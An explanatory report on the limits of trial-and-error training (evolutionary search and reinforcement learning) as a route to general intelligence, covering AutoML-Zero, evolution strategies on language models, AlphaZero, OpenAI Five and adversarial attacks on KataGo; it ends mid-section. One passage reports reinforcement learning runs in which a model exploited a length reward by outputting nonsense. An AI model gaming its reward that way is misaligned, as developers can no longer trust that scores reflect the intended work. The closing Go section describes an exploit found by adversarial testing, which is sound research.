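# Limits of Trial-and-Error Search as a Route to General Intelligence

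## How generate-and-select training works, and the argument that it has a limit

Trial-and-error search is a way to get a computer to do something that nobody knows how to program directly. Any such procedure, called a generate-and-select loop, produces candidate solutions, scores each one, and uses the scores to decide which to keep or make more likely. Most of these loops are forms of evolutionary search or reinforcement learning. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones, and changes the copies at random. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and adjusts so that rewarded actions become more likely.

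Both families have beaten people or hand-made designs on tasks with a clear score, such as classifying images and playing games. Researchers disagree about whether these methods could also produce general intelligence, which roughly means competence across a wide range of tasks, including the ability to learn unfamiliar ones. A computer can count wins and losses in Go, but nobody has a comparable score for reasoning.

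### A loop worked by hand

Every generate-and-select loop needs candidates, a way to vary them, a score, and a selection rule. The candidates can be programs, network designs, moves in a game or written answers, and the loop's search space is the set of all candidates it could produce. The score is called fitness in evolutionary search and reward in reinforcement learning.

Suppose the candidates are strings of six bits and the score is the number of 1s. The search space holds 2⁶ = 64 strings, and the best is 111111. The loop starts with four random strings. In each generation it keeps the two with the highest scores and replaces the other two with copies of the survivors, flipping one random bit in each copy.

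| Start | After generation 1 | After generation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 110100 (score 3) | 110100 (3), survivor | 110110 (4), survivor |
| 011010 (3) | 011010 (3), survivor | 011010 (3), survivor |
| 010010 (2) | 110110 (4), copy of 110100 with bit 5 flipped | 111110 (5), copy of 110110 with bit 3 flipped |
| 000100 (1) | 001010 (2), copy of 011010 with bit 2 flipped | 011011 (4), copy of 011010 with bit 6 flipped |

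In the first generation, one flip raised a string's score and the other lowered one. The second round of selection discarded the copy with the lowered score, along with 110100, which lost a coin toss against another string with a score of 3. After eight scorings, the average score rose from 2.25 to 4 and the best from 3 to 5. The procedure contains no information about which bit should change.

The example is easy because each correct bit earns a point. If the score were 1 for 111111 and 0 for everything else, all four starting strings would score 0, selection would have no basis for favoring any of them, and the loop would be guessing at random among 64 possibilities. Trying 64 strings is feasible, but with 100-bit strings the same scoring rule would leave the loop guessing among about 10³⁰.

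### Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

Evolutionary search now works on much larger objects. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to whole language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. In each round their procedure makes 30 variants of the model by adding a little random noise to every parameter, and scores the answers that each variant gives. It then shifts the original model toward the noise that went with high scores and away from the noise that went with low ones:

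$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\left(R_1\varepsilon_1 + R_2\varepsilon_2 + \dots + R_N\varepsilon_N\right)$$

Here θ is the full set of parameters, εₙ is the noise in variant n, N is the number of variants and α is the step size. Rₙ is variant n's score, rescaled so that the average score is 0, so a below-average variant moves the model in the direction opposite to its noise. Selection is softer than in the bit example because no variant survives intact, but the scores alone still guide the update.

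The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. One model with 3 billion parameters improved from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run on the same model reached 32.5%. The result surprised even Qiu and colleagues, because earlier work of this type had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks a thousandth of the size. However, the result covers only one kind of puzzle, and every run began with a pretrained language model, which had already learned to predict large amounts of text.

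Reinforcement learning has the same four parts in a different form. It usually trains one system instead of a population, and that system varies its behaviour by choosing actions partly at random. A language model learning arithmetic this way writes several answers to the same problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the training procedure changes the parameters so that the right answers become more probable. The system has to keep trying actions it does not yet favour, or it will never find out that one of them works better. In a long game, reinforcement learning can also use a record of which situations came up and which moves followed, whereas plain evolutionary search uses only each player's final result.

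### A score and a gradient

Most neural networks are trained using gradients rather than a generate-and-select loop. Suppose a network that sorts photographs gives a picture of a cat a 30% chance of being a cat. Because the picture is labeled "cat", the size of the error is known, and calculus can be used to work out for every parameter at once whether to raise or lower it, and how much relative to the others. This set of adjustments is called the gradient. Training on text works the same way, with the next word serving as the label.

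*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) explains that backpropagation, the standard way of finding a gradient, computes exact derivatives, while an evolutionary method only runs the altered models and compares their scores. A course text from the Gureckis Lab likens a reward to a grade, since a student who sees only the grade learns how well the exam went but not how to answer any question. In the bit example, a score of 4 for 110110 shows that two bits are wrong, whereas a gradient would be like a teacher pointing to bits 3 and 6.

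Reinforcement learning on a neural network uses a gradient, which can make the distinction seem less clear than it is. The gradient shows how to make a given answer more likely, but the reward alone determines whether it should be more likely. If a correct solution contains one good idea and three useless detours, a reward for the final result reinforces the detours as well.

A bare score also has the advantage of working where no gradient is available. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* describes such a case. The aim was to make a model's answer to a question match its answer to a second question about the first. Because the model handles the two questions separately, standard backpropagation cannot compute a gradient across them, but a score that compares the two answers is easy to compute.

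Toby Ord quantified the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Picking one token out of the whole vocabulary takes about 16 bits of information, but a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token of ordinary training text supplies about 3 bits of new information. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most 1 bit for a whole attempt, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it supplies about 0.08 bits. The model therefore gets at most 0.0001 bits per token from a 10,000-token attempt, and at most 0.000001 bits per token from a million-token attempt.

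As Ord points out, these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a reward for partial success would raise them. Some bits are also not worth learning, such as those that record the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

### Flint on search and design

Some authors use "search" for both generate-and-select training and gradient training. In *Search versus design* (2020), AI safety writer Alex Flint defines search as setting an objective, evaluating many possible artifacts against it and taking the one that ranks highest. Flint counts gradient training as search, treating the gradient step as the way to construct the next artifact. This usage is reasonable for Flint's purpose, but an argument about how many trials one kind of training needs does not automatically apply to the other.

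Flint treats design as the opposite of search. A designer divides a thing, while building it, into parts that each have a short, accurate description of what they do. A driver can use a car without knowing how the engine works, and a mechanic can take the engine apart and find further parts with descriptions of their own. Search does not require such descriptions, so it rarely produces anything that people can take apart in this way. Flint's example is a network that has learned to sort lists of numbers and passes every test. Flint would not stake lives on it for lists longer than any in the tests, at least until someone had worked out what the pieces of the network do.

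Flint says outright that search can find solutions without understandable parts; the worry here is whether those solutions can be trusted. In the companion essay, *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020), Flint describes machine learning in three steps: choose a space of possible policies broad enough to contain a good one, set up a way of evaluating them, and search for one that the evaluation ranks highly. This works so often because recognising a good solution is often easier than designing one. Anyone can check whether an animal has been correctly labelled a cat or a dog, for example, even though hardly anyone can write down rules for telling them apart. Flint argues that evaluation becomes very difficult for sophisticated systems, since an observer cannot, for instance, confirm that a model is honest from its outputs alone. Commenting on the essay, Christiano agreed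 that design had a good record in other fields but said that search was far outperforming it in AI.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), went through dozens of definitions from psychology and reduced them to one: intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

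$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent is π, and μ is an environment, which can be a game, a puzzle or any other task with rewards that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An agent scores high by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones. No computer can calculate K exactly, so real tests can only approximate this definition.

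Legg and Hutter deliberately define intelligence without listing abilities. They treat it as the effect of having whatever capacities help an agent reach its goals, such as reasoning, planning and abstract thought. They also observe that an agent might eventually succeed without much intelligence by trying a vast number of possible solutions, which is why speed of learning matters to them.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what its makers built in and how much practice it has had. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, since developers can increase it as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one in its memory. Given unlimited practice data, it could "solve" any video game, but that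 would give it almost no help in learning the next one. Chollet built a set of puzzles, ARC, to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

The two definitions can rate the same machine differently. If a loop trains a system on a thousand tasks until it excels at every one, the system does well under a performance definition, but its rating under Chollet's depends on how much practice it needs for task 1,001. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions, finds that performance definitions can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially, and that Chollet's approach can be so closely tied to one class of puzzle that it only measures aptitude for those puzzles.

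### The four premises

The argument for a limit runs as follows.

1. A loop improves only what its score rewards.
2. A capacity such as reasoning has no direct score, so anyone who wants a loop to produce it must divide it into parts that a test can check.
3. A system can pass tests of the parts and lack the capacity.
4. Searching for the whole capacity with one overall score takes more trials than anyone can run.

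If all four are true, training on the parts yields a system that may lack the capacity, training on the whole never finishes, and generate-and-select loops will not reach general intelligence in practice. The obstacle is the number of trials required, and the argument does not rule out success with unlimited trials.

This report reconstructs the argument from points made by different people. No single author puts it this way, and some of those people would reject the conclusion. The published doubts are scattered. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list of arguments with sources up to 2019, includes the need for innate knowledge, the large amount of data current methods require, and half a dozen capacities they supposedly lack.

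Chollet supports premise 1 with the example of Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions. Winning models there are often so specialised for the contest that nobody can deploy them on the real problem behind it. The search can sacrifice anything the measure leaves out. The word "rewards" can mislead, however, because a score can favour a quality indirectly when that quality helps to raise it.

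Flint's point about evaluation supports premise 2, as does what Christiano calls inaccessible information, meaning facts that a model may have learned but that nobody can check directly. Herbert Roitblat's *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence* gives a different reason. It distinguishes path problems, where the solver is given a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted moves, from insight problems, where the solver must first find a new way of seeing the problem. A person who sets up a loop has to choose the search space and the score beforehand, so the loop is given a path problem. Roitblat (2025) concludes that people do most of the work credited to current models, and that existing benchmarks cannot show otherwise. Legg and Hutter's formula poses a challenge to premise 2 because it directly scores general intelligence as a whole. A defender of the premise could reply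 that nobody can compute the formula.

Chess is the standard illustration of premise 3. In 1973 Allen Newell listed what the game demands of human players, including planning, evaluation and several varieties of learning, and it seemed to follow that a machine would need the same abilities to win. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with almost none of them. People infer general ability from good chess because humans use general ability to learn the game. That inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill another way. Chollet writes that general abilities make chess possible, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

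The all-or-nothing bit string illustrates premise 4. If every early candidate fails the overall test equally, the loop cannot use the score to choose between them. Ord's figures suggest a similar problem for language models, since long tasks scored only once, at the end, supply very little information per unit of computing. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the figures but disputes the conclusion. It argues that most of the bits in ordinary text are irrelevant to any particular task, whereas the single bit from a reward is entirely about the task. This would explain why reinforcement learning on language models often brings strong gains in as few as ten training steps. The essay concedes that so few bits suffice only when a strong pretrained model is already close to the goal, because learning a language from scratch would take far too many.

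### The main objection

The main objection is that training may produce a general capacity without scoring it directly, because having that capacity may be the easiest way to score well on varied tasks. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximising of reward, so reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows knowledge, learning, perception, language and other abilities. They even suggest that powerful agents learning by trial and error could be a solution to artificial general intelligence.

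Addition shows how this might work. A system that only sees sums of two numbers below 100 can store all 10,000 answers. For pairs of ten-digit numbers, the table would need about 10²⁰ entries, while the schoolbook method of carrying digits fits in a few lines. Scoring only whether sums are correct therefore ends up favouring the method. If reasoning is a similarly compact solution to varied tasks, dividing it into parts is unnecessary and premise 2 fails. A defender of the limit can reply that even a compact solution may be hard to find, which is premise 4.

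Training may also find a shortcut more easily than the capacity itself. In a reply to Christiano, Flint imagines a network that has learned to predict the positions of the planets. Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newton's mechanics, as the most compact way to make the predictions. A commenter objected that ancient astronomers had working predictive models of the sky without Newton's mechanics. In *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), published by TechTalks, Roitblat argues more broadly that the evidence in *Reward is enough* fits its hypothesis, but that Silver and colleagues do not consider other explanations, or how much of the intelligence came from representations that people had built into the systems.

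Much depends on how varied the training tasks are and who supplies them. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that the variety comes from pretraining, where predicting the next token amounts to practising an enormous number of small, odd tasks at once. Reinforcement learning rewards only a few kinds of task. According to the essay, it greatly improves performance on those and leaves performance on the others about the same or slightly worse.

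## Evolving image classifiers

In image classification, a generate-and-select loop has a clear score to select on, the share of pictures a classifier labels correctly. Google researchers applied evolutionary search to this task in two systems that relied on human design to different degrees. AmoebaNet (2018) assembled networks from layers that experts had already designed, while AutoML-Zero (2020) started from empty programs and basic mathematical operations.

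### AmoebaNet

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, evolved a network's architecture, meaning which operations it performs and how they connect. Gradient training on labeled pictures, rather than evolution, set each candidate's parameters. A candidate's score was its accuracy on other pictures after training.

The search space came from an earlier project called NASNet and fixed most of the architecture. Every network was a stack of modules, or cells, of two types. One type kept the image at the same size and the other shrank it. All cells of a type were identical, so the search only had to find two designs. Each cell had five steps, and each step applied an operation to each of two earlier results and added the outputs. The eight available operations were mostly expert-designed layers such as convolutions, which check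 every part of an image for the same small pattern. There were about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to fill in the two cells, though many described the same network.

The population started as 100 random architectures. In each cycle, the procedure drew 25 at random and copied the most accurate one. It usually made one small change to the copy, such as swapping an operation or connecting a step to a different earlier result. It then trained and scored the copy, added it to the population and removed the oldest member.

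The usual practice was to remove the worst member of the sample. But training involves chance, so a mediocre architecture sometimes scores well by luck. If removal depends only on score, a lucky architecture can stay for the whole experiment and produce many copies. If removal depends on age instead, an architecture lasts only if its copies keep scoring well when retrained from scratch. Real and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, and a toy experiment with noisy scores supported it.

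A full run tested 20,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. It took about seven days on 450 graphics processors, or nearly four processor-hours per candidate. The researchers then enlarged the best architecture by hand and trained it on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million larger pictures in 1,000 classes. The enlarged network, a version of AmoebaNet, labeled 83.9% correctly, a record at the time, and was the first evolved network to beat hand-designed ones on ImageNet. Part of the margin came from its size, 469 million parameters. The best hand-designed network in the comparison had 79.5 million and scored 81.5%. A version of AmoebaNet closer to that size, with 86.7 million parameters, scored 82.8%.

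Real and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning and random search on the same search space, five times each. In the reinforcement learning runs, a second neural network proposed architectures and received their accuracy as its reward. Evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, but the two had reached similar accuracy after 20,000 candidates. Random search did worse, although it might have caught up given a very long run.

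*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) points out that experts design this kind of search space to be dense with good candidates, and that advanced methods often do only slightly better in it than random guessing.

### AutoML-Zero

The 2020 system left far more to the search. Each candidate was a program with three parts:

- **Setup** runs once and puts starting values into memory.
- **Predict** reads an example and produces an answer, without access to the correct one.
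- **Learn** runs after Predict during training, reads the correct answer, and can change what is in memory.

The instructions came from a list of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The list included no calculus, so a program that used gradients had to build them out of simpler operations.

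All programs started empty. The loop again copied the best of a random sample and removed the oldest member. A mutation could insert or delete one instruction, replace all the instructions in one of the three parts with random ones, or change one detail of an instruction, such as the memory location it reads. These changes were random, unlike those in later systems where a language model proposes the edits.

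To score each program, the researchers made small two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, such as telling one kind of animal from another. They compressed each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, which made the tasks much faster to run. On each task, the program alternated between Predict and Learn on the training examples, then ran only Predict on new ones. Its score was its median accuracy across several tasks.

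### How rare good programs were

To find out how hard this space was to search, Real and colleagues generated random programs and counted the good ones. In linear regression, where the program has to find the weights in a weighted sum of the inputs, only about 1 program in 10⁷ did better than a standard hand-written method. For other trivial tasks, good programs could be as rare as 1 in 10¹².

The system tested between 2,000 and 10,000 programs per second on each processor core. At the top speed, random guessing would take this long on average to find one good program:

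| Share of programs that are good | One core | 10,000 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁷ | 17 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 in 10¹² | 3.2 years | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in 10²⁰ (hypothetical) | 320 million years | 32,000 years |

The hypothetical row shows how premise 4 could hold even with enormous amounts of computing. The measured figures are also somewhat optimistic, because for these regression tests the researchers allowed only the operations a solution needs and fixed the length of each part to match a known solution. Without that help, random search would have found nothing.

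However, the density of good programs determines only how many tries blind guessing would take. On linear regression, evolution was 5 times more efficient than random search, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. A half-working program scores better than a useless one and gives later mutations something to build on, just as each correct bit earned a point in the six-bit example. Premise 4 therefore holds only if good programs are rare and partial progress goes unrewarded.

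For the main experiments, the researchers lifted the restrictions and used 10,000 processes. A typical run lasted five days, enough to test on the order of 10¹³ programs at the system's usual speed. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program outperformed a small hand-designed neural network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The best program scored 84.06% on full-size two-class CIFAR-10 tasks, against 82.22% for the hand-designed network. The researchers used as much computing to tune the hand-designed network as they did to discover and tune the evolved program. The evolved program also scored higher on three other image datasets.

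The search space still could not express some techniques that the best image classifiers relied on. It had no convolutions, which researchers had supplied ready-made for AmoebaNet. Programs handled one example at a time, so they could not use batch normalization, which rescales values using statistics from a group of examples. There were also no loops or function calls, so the search would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. Real and colleagues suggest that adding loops or function calls could make deeper networks easier to find, but people would have to add them.

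The researchers also had to interpret the evolved code. It was full of useless instructions, so they deleted pieces to see which ones mattered. Sometimes an expression happened to produce a good setting for the search tasks but would have failed on others, so they replaced it by hand. This fits Flint's observation that search rarely produces parts with clear descriptions.

### One training task or a hundred

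An experiment with artificial data bears most directly on premise 1. In each task, a small neural network with random weights, called the teacher, supplied the correct answers, and the evolved program had to match them. When the search used only one task, it found a program that contained the teacher's formula with the weights written in as constants, so the program did not need to learn anything from the training examples.

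With 100 tasks, each requiring different weights, no single set of constants could work. This time the search found a program that learns. It starts with small random weights, makes a prediction, measures the error, and works backwards to adjust both layers of weights. The search had rediscovered backpropagation, although its list of operations contained no derivatives.

The score measured prediction error in both cases. With one task, learning gave programs no advantage, and it did not appear, as premise 1 would predict. With 100 tasks, programs that learned made smaller errors, so the score rewarded learning indirectly, although it still did not measure learning separately. This is consistent with premise 1, but it is also a small, real example of the main objection to premise 2, because the researchers did not have to divide learning into parts and test each one.

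The experiment is weak evidence about general intelligence, though. The researchers reserved part of every program for learning and supplied that part with the correct answers. They allowed only the operations found in a two-layer network with gradient training, and they fixed the number of instructions in each part, with just nine for learning. They also knew that the search space contained a solution. The resulting program can learn one narrow family of functions, and the experiment doesn't show how many trials a capacity like reasoning would take.

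Further experiments showed that the results depended closely on the training conditions. The researchers started the search from the rediscovered network and gave programs only 80 training examples. In 8 of 30 runs, the search added random noise inside the network, a known remedy for too little data. With 800 examples, none of the 30 runs did this. When the researchers cut training from 100 passes over the data to 10, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 under the longer training.

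### Evolution strategies

AmoebaNet and AutoML-Zero evolved designs and programs. Evolution strategies apply random changes directly to a model's parameters, as in the Countdown experiment by Qiu and colleagues. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trace the method to the 1960s, when Ingo Rechenberg's version compared one parent with one altered copy and kept the better of the two. Modern versions instead combine the scores of many altered copies into an estimate of the direction in which the score rises fastest:

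$$g \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\left(f(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_1)\,\varepsilon_1 + \dots + f(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_N)\,\varepsilon_N\right)$$

The symbols are the same as in the update by Qiu and colleagues, except that f is the score before rescaling, and σ, which sets the size of the random changes, is written separately instead of being included in the step size. The model then takes a small step in the direction g.

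Suppose a model has one parameter and a score of 50, and the score rises by 3 for each unit added to the parameter. With σ = 0.1 and noise values of +1 and −1, the two variants score 50.3 and 49.7. The formula gives the correct slope, (50.3 − 49.7) / (2 × 0.1) = 3, without using any information about the model's internals.

With billions of parameters, the estimate becomes very noisy. Each variant changes every parameter at once, so a step toward a high-scoring variant includes irrelevant changes along with useful ones. Averaging over more variants cancels out more of the irrelevant part. According to Dailey and colleagues, the irrelevant part of a step is about √(d/N) times as large as the useful part, where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of variants. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 30 variants, it is about 15,000 times as large. Making the two parts equal would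 take about 7 billion variants.

### Billion-parameter language models

Despite that ratio, Qiu and colleagues improved all seven language models they tried on Countdown with only 30 variants. The models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The average gain was 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the best reinforcement learning method. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4%, while no reinforcement learning run got it above 0.5%.

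They also rewarded a model for giving short answers, without checking whether the answers were right. In some reinforcement learning runs, the model exploited this reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols. This did not happen in the evolution strategies runs, even though they had no penalty for straying from the original model.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) points out that these experiments did not thoroughly check for damage during continued training. That study tested more datasets and concluded that the method can make models lose existing abilities.

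A second 2025 project, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* by Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, greatly reduced the computation needed for large populations. It built each block of random noise from two thin strips of numbers instead of a full table. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Training billion-parameter models with large populations became about a hundred times faster. After 12 hours on 32 graphics processors, a model with 14 billion parameters improved from 13% to 30% on one set of competition mathematics problems and from 7% to 33% on another, but only from 11% to 13% on a third.

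Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. They measured how many bits were needed to encode each byte of unseen text, with fewer bits meaning better predictions. The best result was 3.40, against 3.58 for a model of similar dimensions but a different design that learned by backpropagation. Both models used the same amount of text per training step, but the largest population took about 180 times as many processor-hours as backpropagation. A population of 2 did much worse.

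Pretraining has to change a model much more than fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model. Each variant provides only one number per step, while backpropagation calculates a derivative for every parameter. A larger population provides more numbers and cancels more of the noise. But starting from random parameters does not always require a huge population. Dailey and colleagues steadily improved an untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits with only 16 variants, but the network had just 60,000 parameters.

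### Why 30 variants can be enough

Dailey and colleagues found that for much of a training run on small Sudoku puzzles, nearly every variant did worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving. The obvious explanation for why small populations work, that a few of the 30 variants are better than the original model and the update moves toward them, is therefore often wrong.

In a space with billions of dimensions, random changes of a given σ all have almost exactly the same length, and changes that large damage a well-tuned model by a similar amount in every direction. The small differences in score still show which directions are less harmful. Using these differences to average the changes, then taking a much smaller step than the changes themselves, improves the model. Moving only toward the best of the 30 variants, again with a small step, improved it less. Much smaller random changes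 produced some variants that beat the parent, but training went worse because random fluctuations in the score obscured the real differences.

In this form, the loop does not depend on finding a winning variant. The random part of each step does little harm because a pretrained model can tolerate large random changes. On Sudoku, the benefit of adding variants levelled off at around 30. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved capable models with just two variants after they stopped rescaling the scores. They attribute some earlier failures of small populations to that rescaling, but note that two variants will not always be enough.

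Good candidates can also be common near a pretrained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that the share of random parameter changes that improve a model's score by a given margin rises with model size. They then tried a very simple search that made thousands of random variants, kept the best 50, and combined their answers by vote. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning and evolution strategies, although every answer required running 50 models. Accuracy stayed near zero when the search started from models without pretraining.

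Some of the improvement was superficial. For one model on a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from correcting the format of answers that were already right, and 12.3 from solving problems that the original model had got wrong. The variants that improved most on one task also tended to get worse at others.

These results narrow premise 4 without refuting it. Random search succeeded because pretraining, which relies on gradients, had already brought the model to a region where useful variants were common. AutoML-Zero had no such starting point, and good programs in its search space were as rare as 1 in 10¹². Even near a pretrained model, how common useful variants are depends on the goal. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the random search and found lasting improvements on the school mathematics problems in 12 of 18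 models. It found no lasting improvements in any model for the three behaviours that only a narrow range of parameter changes could bring out.

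## Learning Go and other games by self-play

Some game-playing programs have become stronger than any human without starting from a pretrained model. The best known is AlphaZero, from the AI lab DeepMind. It began with random parameters and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

### How AlphaZero learns

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) combined a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, which serves as a first guess at which moves are good, and a value, v, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

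Before each move, the search tests these guesses by looking ahead. It follows 800 lines of play from the current position, favouring moves at each step that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, and have not been tried often. The network estimates the value of the position at the end of each line, and the search scores each move by averaging the estimates from the lines that include it. If a move looks good at first but allows a strong reply, its average soon falls and the search turns to other moves.

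Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. In the search, A turns out to lose a piece a few moves later, so only 200 of the 800 lines start with A, while 560 start with B and 40 with C. The improved probabilities are 25%, 70% and 5%. During training, AlphaZero picks its move at random in these proportions, with some added noise so that it occasionally tries moves to which the network gives a low probability.

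The same network plays both sides. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared gap between the actual and the estimated result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities, p, match the search's improved ones, π. The third penalizes large parameters, θ, and c sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, training would raise the probability of B from 30% toward 70%. If the network had estimated a value of 0.2 and the player to move then won, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training would also raise the estimate. The updated network plays the next games, where its better predictions improve the search and so produce better moves to train on.

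AlphaZero learns using gradients, but its training targets come from its own search and the final result of each game, not from people. The search provides a target for every position in the game, which gives much more information than the win or loss alone.

For each game, 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated the self-play games and 64 newer ones trained the network. AlphaZero then played 100 games against a leading program:

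| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

At ten games a day, a person would need about 12,000 years to play the 44 million games of chess that AlphaZero played in training. But once trained, AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, which used evaluation rules that people had refined by hand.

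*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong. The method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the one that beat Stockfish at chess could not play Go. They also gave each network a game-specific description of the board and pieces, and gave the search a perfect copy of the rules.

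### Why games suit this kind of training

Exact rules let a computer simulate a game and look ahead without error. The rules also determine who won, so nobody has to grade the play. A lost game uses only computing time and the next can begin at once, whereas a surgeon cannot restart an operation.

Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. A beginner that only played Stockfish would lose every game, so its results would not show which moves were better, as with the all-or-nothing bit string. A player facing a copy of itself wins about half of the games that have a winner, and this remains true as it improves because the copy improves too. Ord calculates that a pass-or-fail result carries the most information at this success rate.

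### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a much messier game, in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, and a team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Games run for about 45 minutes in real time. OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five mostly by self-play. It made about 20,000 decisions per game, while a chess game lasts about 80 moves. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019.

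The program played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts set the order in which its heroes bought items. The program also received the state of the game as numbers, so it did not have to interpret a picture.

Besides rewarding wins, which were the goal, the team used its knowledge of Dota 2 to choose other events to score, such as collecting resources and heroes dying. These extra signals were important for successful training. People therefore supplied some of the partial credit that a single result after 20,000 decisions would not have provided.

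According to OpenAI (2019), the system accumulated about 45,000 years of play over ten months. It spent some of that time adapting to changes in the game and the program. When Berner and colleagues trained a new version with the final settings, it needed two months and about a fifth of the computation, and it won more than 98% of its games against the original. OpenAI acknowledged that gathering so much experience can be impractical outside a simulation, but pointed out that a robot hand it had trained entirely in simulation could turn a real block.

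Adding heroes was harder than expected. Going from 5 to 18 barely slowed training, but after several weeks of training with up to 25, the program played the new heroes about as well as the top 5% of players, which was below professional standard. OpenAI thought a larger network, better-matched opponents or more time might solve the problem. Some skill did transfer without extra training. The program could cooperate with people, although it had only trained with copies of itself as teammates.

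To look for weaknesses, OpenAI let the public play against the system for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% if we exclude the 3,140 games that people abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

### Beating KataGo with bad Go

A stricter test is to train an opponent solely to beat one program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, a freely available Go program that learns by self-play, much like AlphaZero. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It had access to the moves KataGo's network rated highly in any position, but not to the network's parameters.

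The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough for play far above human level, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. It could still win when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily beat the adversary. In ordinary play, KataGo is so strong that the organisers of a 2026 match gave Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the contest roughly even, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

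The adversary wins by exploiting one kind of mistake. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The adversary leads KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to protect the ring in time and loses all of it. An expert player on the research team learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several top programs. KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, recalled in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that other Go programs had the same weakness when people first noticed it, around 2020 or 2021.

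Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs by training new adversaries against each. These are the results for ring attacks:

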